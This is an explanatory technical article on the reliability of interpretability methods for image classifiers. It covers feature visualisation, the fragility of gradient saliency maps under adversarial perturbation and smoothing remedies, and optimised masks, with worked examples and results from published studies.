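The result is least informative in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and colours. In those layers, two crocodile photographs may be barely more alike than a crocodile photograph and a pizza photograph, so the denominator is small and the score is noisy. Geirhos and colleagues excluded a layer only if the denominator was below 0.01. The correlation also compares activations position by position. ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject near the centre, whereas a visualisation may repeat it all over the image, so some of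 the mismatch could come from differences in layout.

Another possible explanation is that visualisations are unfamiliar to the network. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated ρ<sub>same</sub> and ρ<sub>diff</sub> with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard classifiers, and NINCO contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, same-class photographs from either collection still resembled each other much more than visualisations resembled photographs. Modest unfamiliarity therefore can't explain the mismatch, although visualisations may be far less familiar to the network than anything in NINCO.

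This check compared unfamiliar photographs only with each other. A closer control would compare ordinary photographs with drawings of the same class. If drawings also scored near 0 in the middle layers, a low score would give little reason to distrust visualisations.

Görgün and colleagues saw a similar separation near the end of ResNet-50. They plotted the activations of the network's second-to-last layer in two dimensions for photographs and visualisations of five dog breeds. The photographs formed five clusters. The visualisations made with the Fourier method were all in one spot, far from any photograph, while those made with VITAL were in the middle of the clusters for their breeds. But VITAL was designed to match the activations of real photographs.

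A visualisation can pass the path comparison and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues point out that it could show a realistic cow in a field when the unit responds only to the grass.

### Units that never respond to a photograph

An earlier version of *Don't trust your eyes* also counted silent units, which have zero activation for every photograph in the ImageNet training set. The final version omits this count. A unit here is one position in one channel. Silent units made up 4.36% of units in ResNet-18, 2.28% in ResNet-50 and 3.18% in ResNet-152. Inception-V1 had only 11 silent units. The number of channels silent at every position was 8 in ResNet-18, 156 in ResNet-50, 433 in ResNet-152 and zero in Inception-V1.

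Geirhos and colleagues then visualised five silent channels and five active ones from the same layer of ResNet-50. Silent channels contribute nothing to the classification of any training photograph, but the two sets of visualisations had no obvious differences. Because a silent channel's visualisation can have patterns as rich as any other channel's, a detailed picture is not evidence that the network uses the pattern.

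They connect this to a distinction from neuroscience between what activates a neuron, which depends on its inputs, and the neuron's function, which also depends on where its output goes. In 1988, Lehky and Sejnowski found units in a network that looked like edge detectors when judged by their inputs, but whose outputs helped to determine whether a shaded surface was convex or concave. Feature visualisation shows only what activates a unit, so it would miss this function.

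Silent units may contribute to the mismatch in the path comparison, as Geirhos and colleagues suggest, but they can't contribute much, because that comparison used Inception-V1, which has only 11 of them.

### What can anyone infer from a maximum?

Even if the search finds the images that activate a unit most and least, we may learn little from them about how the unit responds to other images.

For example, two units might each respond to a single brightness value *x* between 0 and 1, the first with an activation of *x* and the second with an activation of *x*<sup>100</sup>. Both have their minimum of 0 at *x* = 0 and their maximum of 1 at *x* = 1, so their visualisations are identical. At *x* = 0.9, however, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is about 0.00003. If someone who had seen only the visualisations guessed a single value for both activations, the guess would be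 wrong by at least about 0.45 for one of the units.

Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let *D* be any rule that turns the two extreme images and their activations into a prediction for every other image. For any unit *f*, there is another unit *f′* with exactly the same visualisations for which

$$\max_x \, \lvert f'(x) - D(x) \rvert \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}\big)$$

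Guessing the midpoint of a function's range is never wrong by more than half the range, and seeing the images that produce its minimum and maximum can't improve that guarantee. The proof uses two simple functions that share these extreme images. Moving from the minimum image to the maximum one, the first function stays at its minimum until halfway and then rises to its maximum, while the second rises at once and reaches its maximum by halfway. At the halfway point they differ by the whole range, so any single guess is wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

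The theorem still holds if the user knows that the unit belongs to a neural network, that training minimised the network's average error, or that the activation only rises (or only falls) as pixels get brighter. If the function is convex, meaning it never curves downwards, the unavoidable error falls to a quarter of the range. Even then, no rule can always tell whether the response to a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

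Linear units can be ambiguous too. Consider an image with two pixels, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and two units:

$$f(x) = 0.99\,x_1 + 0.01\,(1 - x_2) \qquad g(x) = 0.01\,x_1 + 0.99\,(1 - x_2)$$

Both *f* and *g* are most active when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and least active when the colours are reversed. But if both pixels are white, *f* is 0.99 and *g* is 0.01. The visualisation shows the sign of each pixel's weight but not its size.

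An image prior can help here. If the search maximises *w*·*x* − λ‖*x* − *m*‖², where *m* is a mid-grey image and λ is large enough to keep the pixels in range, the best image is *m* + *w*/(2λ). Each pixel's difference from grey is proportional to its weight, so the picture shows the relative sizes of the weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty of this kind could make linear functions predictable. A deep network has no single set of weights to recover this way.

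### What output stability adds

The example with *x*<sup>100</sup> depends on a very steep rise near the maximum. A limit on steepness would rule it out. Suppose the activation changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between images (such a function is called *L*-Lipschitz). Then at distance *d* from the most activating image,

$$f(x) \ge f_{\max} - L\,d$$

If the activation ranges from 0 to 1 and *L* is 5, the activation at a distance *d* from the visualisation must stay above 0.5 as long as 1 − 5*d* > 0.5, which means *d* < 0.1. A high activation is therefore guaranteed only within 0.1 of the visualisation. By the same reasoning, the activation must be low within 0.1 of the least activating image. Elsewhere it could be high or low.

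Geirhos and colleagues measure distance by the largest change to any pixel value, so a distance of 0.1 allows each value to change by up to about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. An image within that distance is a slightly altered copy of the visualisation, and no photograph is likely to be that close.

Greater stability enlarges the region, but only up to a limit. Two images can be at most 1 apart by this measure, and the activation ranges from 0 to 1, so *L* is at least 1 and the guaranteed distance, 0.5/*L*, is at most 0.5. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and at least one of them will almost certainly differ from the visualisation by more than half the brightness range. So the maximum response to the visualisation cannot guarantee a high response to a real photograph, however stable the unit is.

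Euclidean distance gives a slightly better result. If a typical value differs by 0.3 between the photograph and the visualisation, the two images are about 116 apart, and the guarantee covers the photograph if *L* is below 0.0043. But *L* must be at least about 0.0026 for the activation to span its whole range, so the unit would have to respond nearly as gradually as any function with that range can on these images.

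Stability may still help in ways that a guarantee does not capture. Geirhos and colleagues found that visualisations and photographs activated units at more similar levels in a robust ResNet-50 than in an ordinary one. In the robust network, some photographs activated a unit slightly more than its visualisation did.

### How much do the theorems matter in practice?

The theorems are worst-case results. They show that some unit with the same visualisation would produce a large error on some image, but not that trained networks contain many such units or that those images include photographs. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce. They leave open how often it does. The theorems apply equally to the photographs that activate a unit most, because two units can share their top photographs and still differ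 on the rest.

Geirhos and colleagues also define understanding a unit strictly, as being able to predict its response to any image. Someone who only uses a visualisation to form a hypothesis, then tests that hypothesis on photographs, does not need to predict every response. Geirhos and colleagues say they don't consider feature visualisation a dead end, and Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the method would never be enough on its own.

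*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) combines feature visualisation with other tools. One method extracts the concepts that a ResNet uses, another estimates how important each concept is to a class, and MACO then produces a picture of each concept. The importance estimates can expose silent channels, which the network doesn't use even though their pictures look meaningful.

The theorems and the path comparison both assume that nobody has tampered with the network. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a network can be altered to produce misleading visualisations while its behaviour on photographs barely changes.

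### Can people predict a unit's response?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested Olah and colleagues' visualisations on people. Participants saw reference images for a channel of Inception-V1, either visualisations or photographs, then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly. One was among the photographs that activated it most, and the other was among those that activated it least. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

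| Reference images | Correct with visualisations | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine most and nine least activating, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine most and nine least activating, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One most activating image, second experiment | 65% | 73% |

Participants who saw no references scored close to chance, so visualisations helped. Photographs helped more, and people who saw them gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and with more confidence. Experts did no better than lay people. Choosing channels that looked easy to interpret made no significant difference either, so an unlucky selection of channels doesn't seem to explain the result.

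The high scores may overstate how well people understood the channels. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the least activating images make it obvious that a unit does not detect corn. A participant can then reject the photograph of corn and answer correctly without knowing what the unit does detect. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants said that the least activating images were important to their decisions. The results from the group without references don't rule this out, because that group did not see those images.

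This trick is probably easier with photographs, which show recognisable objects, so it may explain part of their lead. It can't explain all of it, because photographs were still 8 points ahead when participants saw just one strongly activating image and had nothing to reject.

Photographs also have an advantage in this task because accompanying features, such as the grass behind a dog, can give away the right answer. Visualisations are supposed to isolate what causes a unit to activate. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim. They used the task that Fel and colleagues later adopted for MACO, in which people guess which of two partly covered copies of a photograph activates a unit more. Each copy was covered by a square of 90 by 90 pixels, placed where it reduced the activation most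 in one copy and least in the other.

People were right 67% of the time with visualisations, 66% to 67% with photographs and other kinds of reference, and 60% with no references. Photographs lost the lead they had in the earlier task, which fits the idea that the lead came partly from accompanying features. But visualisations had no lead either, and they raised accuracy by only 7 points over no references. Two simple rules did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied part of the photograph.

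The task itself may have limited the scores, so their similarity doesn't prove that all the references were equally informative. One group saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch, which nearly gives away the answer, but that group did no better. The study's two first authors, who had designed the task, beat the other participants by only 1 to 6 points. People also tended to do better when the two squares' effects on the activation differed more, and in many trials there may have been little difference to predict.

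### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

These two studies used only Inception-V1, the network for which researchers had largely developed the visualisation method. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first task to nine networks and 767 units, and collected more than 130,000 responses. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Visualisations were less helpful than photographs for every network tested with them, which excluded vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make visualisations for them. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than Inception-V1.

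Visualisations of a robust ResNet-50 were significantly more helpful than those of an ordinary one, and more helpful than those of every other network except Inception-V1. This is evidence that robustness makes visualisations more informative about photographs as well as better to look at. Photographs that strongly activated the same units were still much more helpful, though.

The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP. They replaced the most extreme photographs with ones at the 99th percentile of activation, which still activate the unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 photographs do. Scores fell almost to chance with visualisations, and also fell sharply with reference photographs.

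This is a practical case of the example with *x* and *x*<sup>100</sup>. People who had seen only the images that activate a unit most could recognise others that activate it almost as strongly, but could not predict how it responds to images that activate it somewhat less. Some of the drop was inevitable, because the two photographs in each trial now differed less in how strongly they activated the unit. But a method that shows only what activates a unit most, whether with optimised images or photographs, seems to leave much of the unit's behaviour unexplained.

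Geirhos and colleagues used the scores for 84 units of Inception-V1 to test whether more linear units are easier to understand. For each unit, they ran feature visualisation starting from each of 20 photographs that activated it strongly. They measured the angle between successive gradients, which is small if the unit is nearly linear around the photograph. Units with smaller angles at the start of the search tended to have higher human scores, with a correlation of −0.36 (*p* = 0.001).

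The relationship is modest and depends on the measure. Over all 512 steps, the correlation shrank to −0.13 and was no longer significant. A second measure, how far the search strayed from a straight line between its first and last images, was almost uncorrelated with the scores (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary. If it holds up, low curvature near real photographs would matter more than low curvature along the whole search, which makes sense because the participants were predicting responses to photographs.

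VITAL has the best results in human studies so far. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate how well pictures of classes matched a given word, and how well pictures of inner units matched the images that activated those units most. VITAL received far more high ratings than the other methods in both tasks. In a third task, people described a class picture without seeing its label. Their descriptions of VITAL's pictures were closer to the correct class name, with a median similarity more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods, on a scale where identical meanings would score about 1.

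The third task is the most convincing, because participants had no label to influence them. The rating task for inner units favours VITAL, because it compares the pictures with the kind of images that VITAL is designed to match. None of the three tasks tested whether people could predict responses to less extreme photographs, where the older visualisations had hardly helped.

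## Why can a saliency map change when the prediction does not?

A classifier's prediction depends on its class scores, but a gradient saliency map depends on how steeply one score changes as the pixels change. Two images can have the same scores but different slopes, just as two spots on a mountain can be at the same height but face opposite ways. Pixel changes that are hard to see can therefore change the map drastically while barely changing the class probabilities.

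### Three maps built from gradients

The plain map that Simonyan and colleagues used shows the size of each entry in the input gradient, ∇*S*<sub>c</sub>(*x*). A second method, gradient times input, multiplies each entry by the value of its pixel:

$$M(x) = x \odot \nabla S_c(x)$$

If the score is *w*·*x*, the entry for pixel *i* is *w*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>, which is the pixel's contribution to the score. But a black pixel has the value zero, so it gets zero importance even if its being black affects the prediction.

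Both methods can miss an important pixel when the score levels off. Suppose the score is min(2*x*, 1), where *x* is the brightness of a single pixel. If the pixel is white (*x* = 1), the score is at its maximum and the slope is zero, so both maps give no importance to the only pixel there is. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slopes between the baseline *x′* and the photograph:

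$$M(x) = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 \nabla S_c\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt$$

In the example, with a black baseline, the slope is 2 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 1, so the pixel gets credit for the whole score. In general, the entries add up to *S*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) − *S*<sub>c</sub>(*x′*), a property called completeness.

The baseline is a choice, though, and common options such as a black image or noise can give different explanations (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026, *FRInGe*). Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this type depends on a choice like this. They cite a study of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

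### An example with two pixels

For an image with two pixels, *x* and *y*, a network with one ReLU can compute the score max(*x*, *y*) as *y* + max(0, *x* − *y*). The score is 1 at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), and the two images differ by less than three brightness steps per pixel. But the gradient is (1, 0) at the first image and (0, 1) at the second, so all the importance moves from *x* to *y*. The gradient changes abruptly because the score has a kink along the line *x* = *y*, which runs between the two images.

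Softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \tfrac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping, and a smaller β makes the rise more gradual. The table shows each method's output for the two images.

| Map | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
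| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0.5) | (0.02, 0.48) | (0, 0.50) |
| Gradient with softplus, β = 1 | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) |

With a black baseline at (0, 0), integrated gradients flips as completely as the plain gradient, because the line from the baseline to each input stays on that input's side of the kink. With a baseline at (0, 0.5), both lines run almost entirely on the same side, so the two maps nearly agree. Whether averaging along a line helps therefore depends on where the kinks are.

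Softplus makes the two gradients almost equal, but it also raises the score at both images from 1 to about 1.69, so the stable map belongs to a slightly different function. With β = 100, softplus follows the ReLU much more closely, but the gradients are (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73), so much of the flip returns.

### How to measure a change in a map

Two common measures of change in a saliency map use only the pixels' ranking by importance. Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete rankings. Top-*k* overlap is the share of the *k* most important pixels that remain in the top *k* after the image changes.

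Rankings can exaggerate a change when many pixels have nearly equal values. In the softplus row of the table, no entry changes by more than 0.005, but the pixels swap ranks, so the rank correlation is −1 and the top-1 overlap is zero, just as in the complete flip in the first row. On a real map, the overlap can also fall when a highlighted edge shifts by one pixel, which a viewer might not notice.

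The local Lipschitz estimate uses the values themselves. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, define it as the largest change in the map per unit of change in the image, among all images *z* within a distance ε of the original image *x*:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\lVert z - x \rVert \le \varepsilon} \frac{\lVert M(z) - M(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert z - x \rVert_2}$$

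In the two-pixel example, the gradient changes by 1.41 over a distance of 0.0141, a ratio of 100. If the images were ten times closer, the ratio would be 1,000, and it has no upper limit. With softplus and β = 1, the ratio is only 0.5. Doubling every value in a map doubles the estimate, so it isn't a fair way to compare methods whose maps are on different scales.

Maximum sensitivity, as Martino and Tschiatschek compute it, removes this problem by first rescaling each map to length one. It then takes the largest ratio over a handful of random changes δ:

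$$\text{MaxSens}(x) = \max_{m} \frac{\lVert \hat{M}(x + \delta_m) - \hat{M}(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert \delta_m \rVert_2}$$

where *M̂* is the rescaled map. Despite the name, this isn't the worst case, because nobody has searched for the most damaging change. Random samples can easily miss it.

### Random noise and worst-case changes

Ghorbani and colleagues compared random and worst-case changes in a study released in 2017 and published in 2019. They used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, the network SqueezeNet and three kinds of map: plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (which compares activations with those for a reference image). They scaled each map's entries to add up to one, so only relative importance counted.

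The baseline was to shift every pixel value up or down at random by the same amount. In all three kinds of map, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 after shifts of 8 brightness steps. Two unrelated maps of 224 by 224 pixels would share about 2% of their top 1,000 by chance, so the maps kept some of their structure.

The maps look more alike than the loss of overlap suggests. According to the appendix, random noise did not substantially change their overall shape, although small areas were sensitive. Much of the lost overlap may come from changes in ranking among pixels that are neighbours or have nearly equal saliency.

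A 300-step search found the worst-case changes, using the same limit on each pixel value and without changing the predicted class. One version of the search lowered the importance of the highest-ranked pixels, and another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. Both reduced the rank correlation and the overlap far more than random noise did. Moving the centre of mass changed the maps most visibly. The classifier's confidence did not change significantly.

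A third version of the attack concentrated importance in a chosen region. In one photograph of a trailer truck, it moved the focus of all three kinds of map to a cloud above the truck, while the classifier still recognised the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt, but the attacks worked on it too.

Maps for the small CIFAR-10 images were more resistant to small changes. Ghorbani and colleagues see this as support for the idea that more pixels make a map more fragile, because more tiny effects can add up. But they used a different network for CIFAR-10, so image size may not be the only reason.

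### Why the score can stay still

When the image changes by a small amount δ, the score *S* changes by about ∇*S*·δ and its gradient changes by about *H*δ. Here *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *S*, which also determines how two searches diverge. To change the map without changing the prediction, an attacker needs a small δ for which *H*δ is large and ∇*S*·δ is close to zero.

Ghorbani and colleagues' simplest example of a vulnerable model has a saliency map that doesn't change when scaled as in their experiments. The model is a single unit, *S* = *g*(*w*·*x*), where *g* is a curved function. Its gradient is *g′*(*w*·*x*)*w*, so any change to the image multiplies every entry of the gradient by the same factor. Scaling the map to add up to one cancels that factor.

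With several units the gradient becomes a mixture of patterns:

$$\nabla S(x) = \sum_j v_j \, g'(w_j \cdot x)\, w_j$$

A small change to the image can strengthen one pattern and weaken another while the total score stays the same. In the two-pixel example, moving along (1, −1) swaps the pixels' importance and can leave the score at 1. Moving in the perpendicular direction, (1, 1), raises the score without changing the map.

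Ghorbani and colleagues looked for the same separation in a trained network. They replaced the ReLUs with softplus and retrained the network, because a ReLU network has no curvature between its kinks. Then, for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they measured the angle between the direction that changes the score fastest and the direction that changes the map fastest. They plotted the angles without giving an average and described the two directions as orthogonal.

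Two random directions among 3,072 pixel values typically come within about 1° of a right angle, so near-right angles are less remarkable than they sound. The result suggests that the fragile directions for the prediction and the explanation have little to do with each other, but it does not reveal any special opposition between them. This weak relationship is enough for an attacker to change the saliency map without changing the prediction.

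### Copying the map of another image

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made maps match a chosen target. They picked two ImageNet photographs at random, computed the map *h*<sup>t</sup> of one, and altered the other by gradient descent to minimise

$$\lVert h(x + \delta) - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(x + \delta) - g(x) \rVert^2$$

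Here *h* is the map, *g* is the classifier's full output and γ sets how strongly the search penalises changes to that output. Dombrowski and colleagues ran the search on a softplus copy of the network, which has the curvature the search needs, and then tested the finished images on the original ReLU network.

They repeated this with 100 images for each of six methods on VGG-16. Three were the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The other three (guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution) also work backwards from the score to the pixels, but use different rules for passing values back through the network. For all six, the manipulated maps closely resembled their targets. In one example, the map for a photograph of a dog looked like the map for a cat. In another, the map showed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

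No image changed class, and the median change in the output, measured as the Euclidean length of the change across all the class probabilities, was around 0.001. In a typical case, then, no single probability moved by more than that. The method also worked on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that maps can be manipulated "arbitrarily". This claim goes a little beyond the main experiment, in which every target was the real map of another photograph, but the written message suggests that targets need not be realistic.

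### How curvature limits the change

All the images with the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a hiking map but in many more dimensions. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so it can turn only where the surface bends. Dombrowski and colleagues used this to prove a limit on how much a map can change between two images *p* and *q* with the same score:

$$\lVert n(p) - n(q) \rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}| \, d(p, q) \;\le\; \beta\, C \, d(p, q)$$

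Here *n* is the gradient divided by its length, λ<sub>max</sub> is the largest curvature of the surface near *p*, and *d*(*p*, *q*) is the shortest distance from *p* to *q* along the surface. Curvature is turning per unit of distance, so the total turn is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled. The constant *C* depends on the network's weights.

The theorem requires a softplus network, because a ReLU surface has creases where the curvature is infinite. The part of the surface near *p* must also be in one piece, or there might be no route between the two images. The gradient's length must also stay above some positive number *c*. The curvature equals a second derivative divided by this length, so it could grow without limit if the score flattened out.

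In the two-pixel example with β = 1, the maximum curvature is 0.707 and the images are 0.0141 apart along the surface. The bound is therefore 0.010, and the actual change in the normalised gradient is also 0.010. With β = 1,000, the curvature is 707 and the bound is at least 10, which is too large to be informative because two unit vectors are never more than 2 apart.

The second inequality is even looser for a deep network, because *C* multiplies the norms of the weights in every layer. If each of 16 layers had a norm of 10, *C* would be more than 10<sup>32</sup> divided by *c*. The inequality shows that reducing β tightens the limit, but it is too loose to give a useful number for a network like VGG-16.

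The first inequality is more informative about causes. A map can change a lot between two similar images if the surface bends sharply, or if it folds so that the images are close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. But the theorem only sets a maximum on the change, so high curvature does not guarantee that a map will change. The theorem also covers only the normalised gradient. The attacks on the other five methods are evidence that they have a similar problem, but the theorem does not prove it.

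### Smoothing the map

The bound suggests a remedy, which Dombrowski and colleagues call β-smoothing. They keep the ReLU network for predictions but compute the map from a copy with softplus units and a β of about 1. Doing this with manipulated images recovered the original maps. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but this was much less effective than attacking an ordinary map.

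SmoothGrad, an older method, averages the gradients of *N* noisy copies of the image:

$$M(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla S_c(x + \epsilon_i)$$

If the noise on each pixel in the two-pixel example has a standard deviation of 0.1, about half of the noisy copies fall on each side of the kink. The average gradient is then (0.53, 0.47) at the first image and (0.47, 0.53) at the second.

For a network with a single ReLU, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad with a certain bell-shaped noise gives exactly the softplus gradient. They have no proof for deeper networks, but SmoothGrad and β-smoothing gave similar-looking maps there and resisted attacks about equally well. β-smoothing needs only one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50.

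By this equivalence, β = 1 in the two-pixel example corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8 in the difference between the pixels, which is more than the whole brightness range. The map then shows the average slope over a large region around the photograph instead of the slope at the photograph.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, tested using the smoothed network for predictions as well as saliency maps. They trained a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and then replaced its ReLUs with a smoother function. The maps became almost perfectly stable, but accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, no better than guessing.

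Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this loss because they still use the original network to make predictions. But if the smoothed copy would fail at the task, it is unclear how well its map explains the original network's decisions. The two studies may have used different values of β, so their copies may have been closer to the original than those in the other study.

### Explanations that need no gradients

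Some methods treat the classifier as a black box. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how the score changes. LIME hides random combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP estimates each region's average contribution across many combinations. None of these methods uses the gradient, so one might expect them to be more stable.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that explanation methods that hide parts of the image were generally less stable than those that use gradients. They measured stability by estimating the local Lipschitz value for explanations of 100 handwritten digits. LIME was especially sensitive. It works with whole regions of the image, so a small change can alter the importance of many pixels at once.

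The search for the worst case tried only 40 altered images for each of LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run, compared with 200 for the other methods. The estimates for these two could therefore be further from their true worst cases. The methods' maps may also be on different scales, which makes the exact ranking less certain.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also applied the search to a plain gradient map for a photograph of a bull mastiff. A ResNet gave the original a probability of 0.7308 and the altered copy 0.7307, but the two maps were very different.

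Explanations that point to training examples can also change. Ghorbani and colleagues tested influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected a prediction, on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers. When they changed each pixel value by at most 8 brightness steps, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

### What measurements from 2026 add

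Recent measurements show that the problem persists in standard networks, but its size varies a lot. Mehrpanah and colleagues searched for the small change to the image that turned each gradient map furthest. They then scaled the maps from before and after the change to length one and measured the distance between them. This distance can range from 0, if the direction stays the same, to 2, if it reverses. It averaged 0.61 for an ordinary ResNet-50, equivalent to a turn of about 35°, and 0.11 for a vision transformer, or about 6°.

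Vision transformers normally use smooth activation functions, but these can't explain why this transformer's maps were steadier than the ResNet's, because Mehrpanah and colleagues gave it ReLUs. The transformer was less accurate than the ResNet (67% compared with 77%), and both were trained on a small dataset. The search took only ten steps, so a longer one might find larger changes in both networks.

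Martino and Tschiatschek measured the maximum sensitivity of integrated gradients on six ImageNet networks, using 64 images for each and ten random changes of at most 0.02 per value.

| Network | Median maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.038 |
| VGG-19 | 0.068 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.083 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.083 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.090 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.092 |

These numbers look small because the measure divides by the length of the noise, which is about 4.5 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. For ResNet-50, a sensitivity of 0.092 means that the map moved by about 0.41 on the scale from 0 to 2, or roughly 24°. That is a large change for random noise to cause, though it may be mostly the kind of local reshuffling that Ghorbani and colleagues saw. The new method proposed alongside these measurements replaces the straight line from the baseline with a path based on the classifier's probabilities.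 It was steadier than integrated gradients on only two of the six networks.

A saliency method that is stable on one type of network may not be stable on another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks. Methods based on class activation mapping, which combine the channels of a late layer into a coarse map, had limited stability on transformers in which attention can connect every image patch to every other. Attention rollout, which traces the strength of these connections through the layers, was consistently stable but poor at locating the object.

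Curvature doesn't explain the stability of attention maps in the same way. A softmax makes the attention weights add up to one, and Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that how much the map can change depends on how concentrated those weights can become. If the attention on two patches can go from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the map can move by a Euclidean distance of 1.41. If each weight has to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, the map can move by at most 0.28. An attention map that spreads its weight evenly over the image is therefore hard to change, but it shows little about which pixels are important.

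## What goes wrong when an explanation is found by optimisation?

An optimised mask is found by searching for the smallest region of an image that changes the classifier's decision when hidden, and a counterfactual explanation is found by searching for the smallest change to the image that leads to a different decision. Both searches usually follow the classifier's gradient for many steps, so they can use the same invisible patterns as an unrestricted feature visualisation. The result can then change the decision without showing anything that helped the classifier recognise the object.

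### How an optimised mask works

Fong and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. A mask *m* gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. A pixel with the value 1 stays as it is, and a pixel with the value 0 becomes heavily blurred. The search minimises

$$\lambda_1 \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau \big[ f_c(\Phi(x_\tau; m)) \big]$$

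The first term adds up how much the mask hides. The second penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, raised to the power β, so it favours smooth masks. In the third, *x*<sub>τ</sub> is the image after a small random shift τ, Φ blurs it according to the mask, and *f*<sub>c</sub> is the probability that the classifier still gives to class *c*.

Fong and Vedaldi explained GoogLeNet's decisions this way, using 300 steps of Adam with λ<sub>1</sub> = 0.0001, λ<sub>2</sub> = 0.01 and β = 3. They used a mask of only 28 by 28 cells, enlarged it to cover the image and then smoothed it. They started the search from a blurred circle in the centre, just large enough to suppress the class score by 99%.

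With these weights, hiding 100 of the 784 cells adds only 0.01 to the first term. Ignoring the penalty for edges, hiding them lowers the total if it reduces the class probability by more than one percentage point. A sudden jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring cells also adds 0.01, but the same rise spread over four equal steps adds only 4 × (1/4)³ × 0.01, or about 0.0006. The masks therefore tend to have soft edges.

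### Hiding the object or attacking the classifier

A mask with a value for every pixel can lower the score while hiding almost nothing. Suppose a greyscale image has 224 by 224 pixels, each 0.4 away from the flat grey that the mask moves hidden pixels towards. Suppose also that the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. Moving towards the flat grey lowers the score for about half of the 50,176 pixels. If the mask moves only those pixels, each by 2% of the way, each changes by about two brightness steps and the score falls by 2.0.

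The first term, the size penalty, is the same for this faint pattern as for hiding 502 pixels completely. Hiding those pixels would lower the score by the same 2.0 at most, and only if all 502 supported the class. If the weights in a solid patch of that size had random signs, hiding it would typically change the score by only 0.09. The size penalty therefore does not make the search favour the object.

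Fong and Vedaldi saw this happen with weaker restrictions. In a photograph of a cup, the mask added structured swirls along the rim. In another, it drew sharp shapes in the sky instead of hiding a pole. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) has an even clearer case, in which a mask changed a photograph almost imperceptibly and the classifier no longer recognised the tabby cat in it.

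Blurring makes such tricks harder than a flat colour or noise does, because it cannot easily create sharp contrasts. The coarse mask also helps by reducing the number of values the search can adjust from 50,176 to 784. Enlarging and smoothing the mask reduces a checkerboard of single cells to about 3% of its strength. The smoothness term alone would not stop a faint checkerboard, because it cubes the differences between neighbouring cells. If those differences are 0.1, the penalty for the whole mask is only 0.015, compared with 0.28 for one sharp edge from top to bottom. The random shifts, of up to three pixels, discourage patterns that work in only one exact position.

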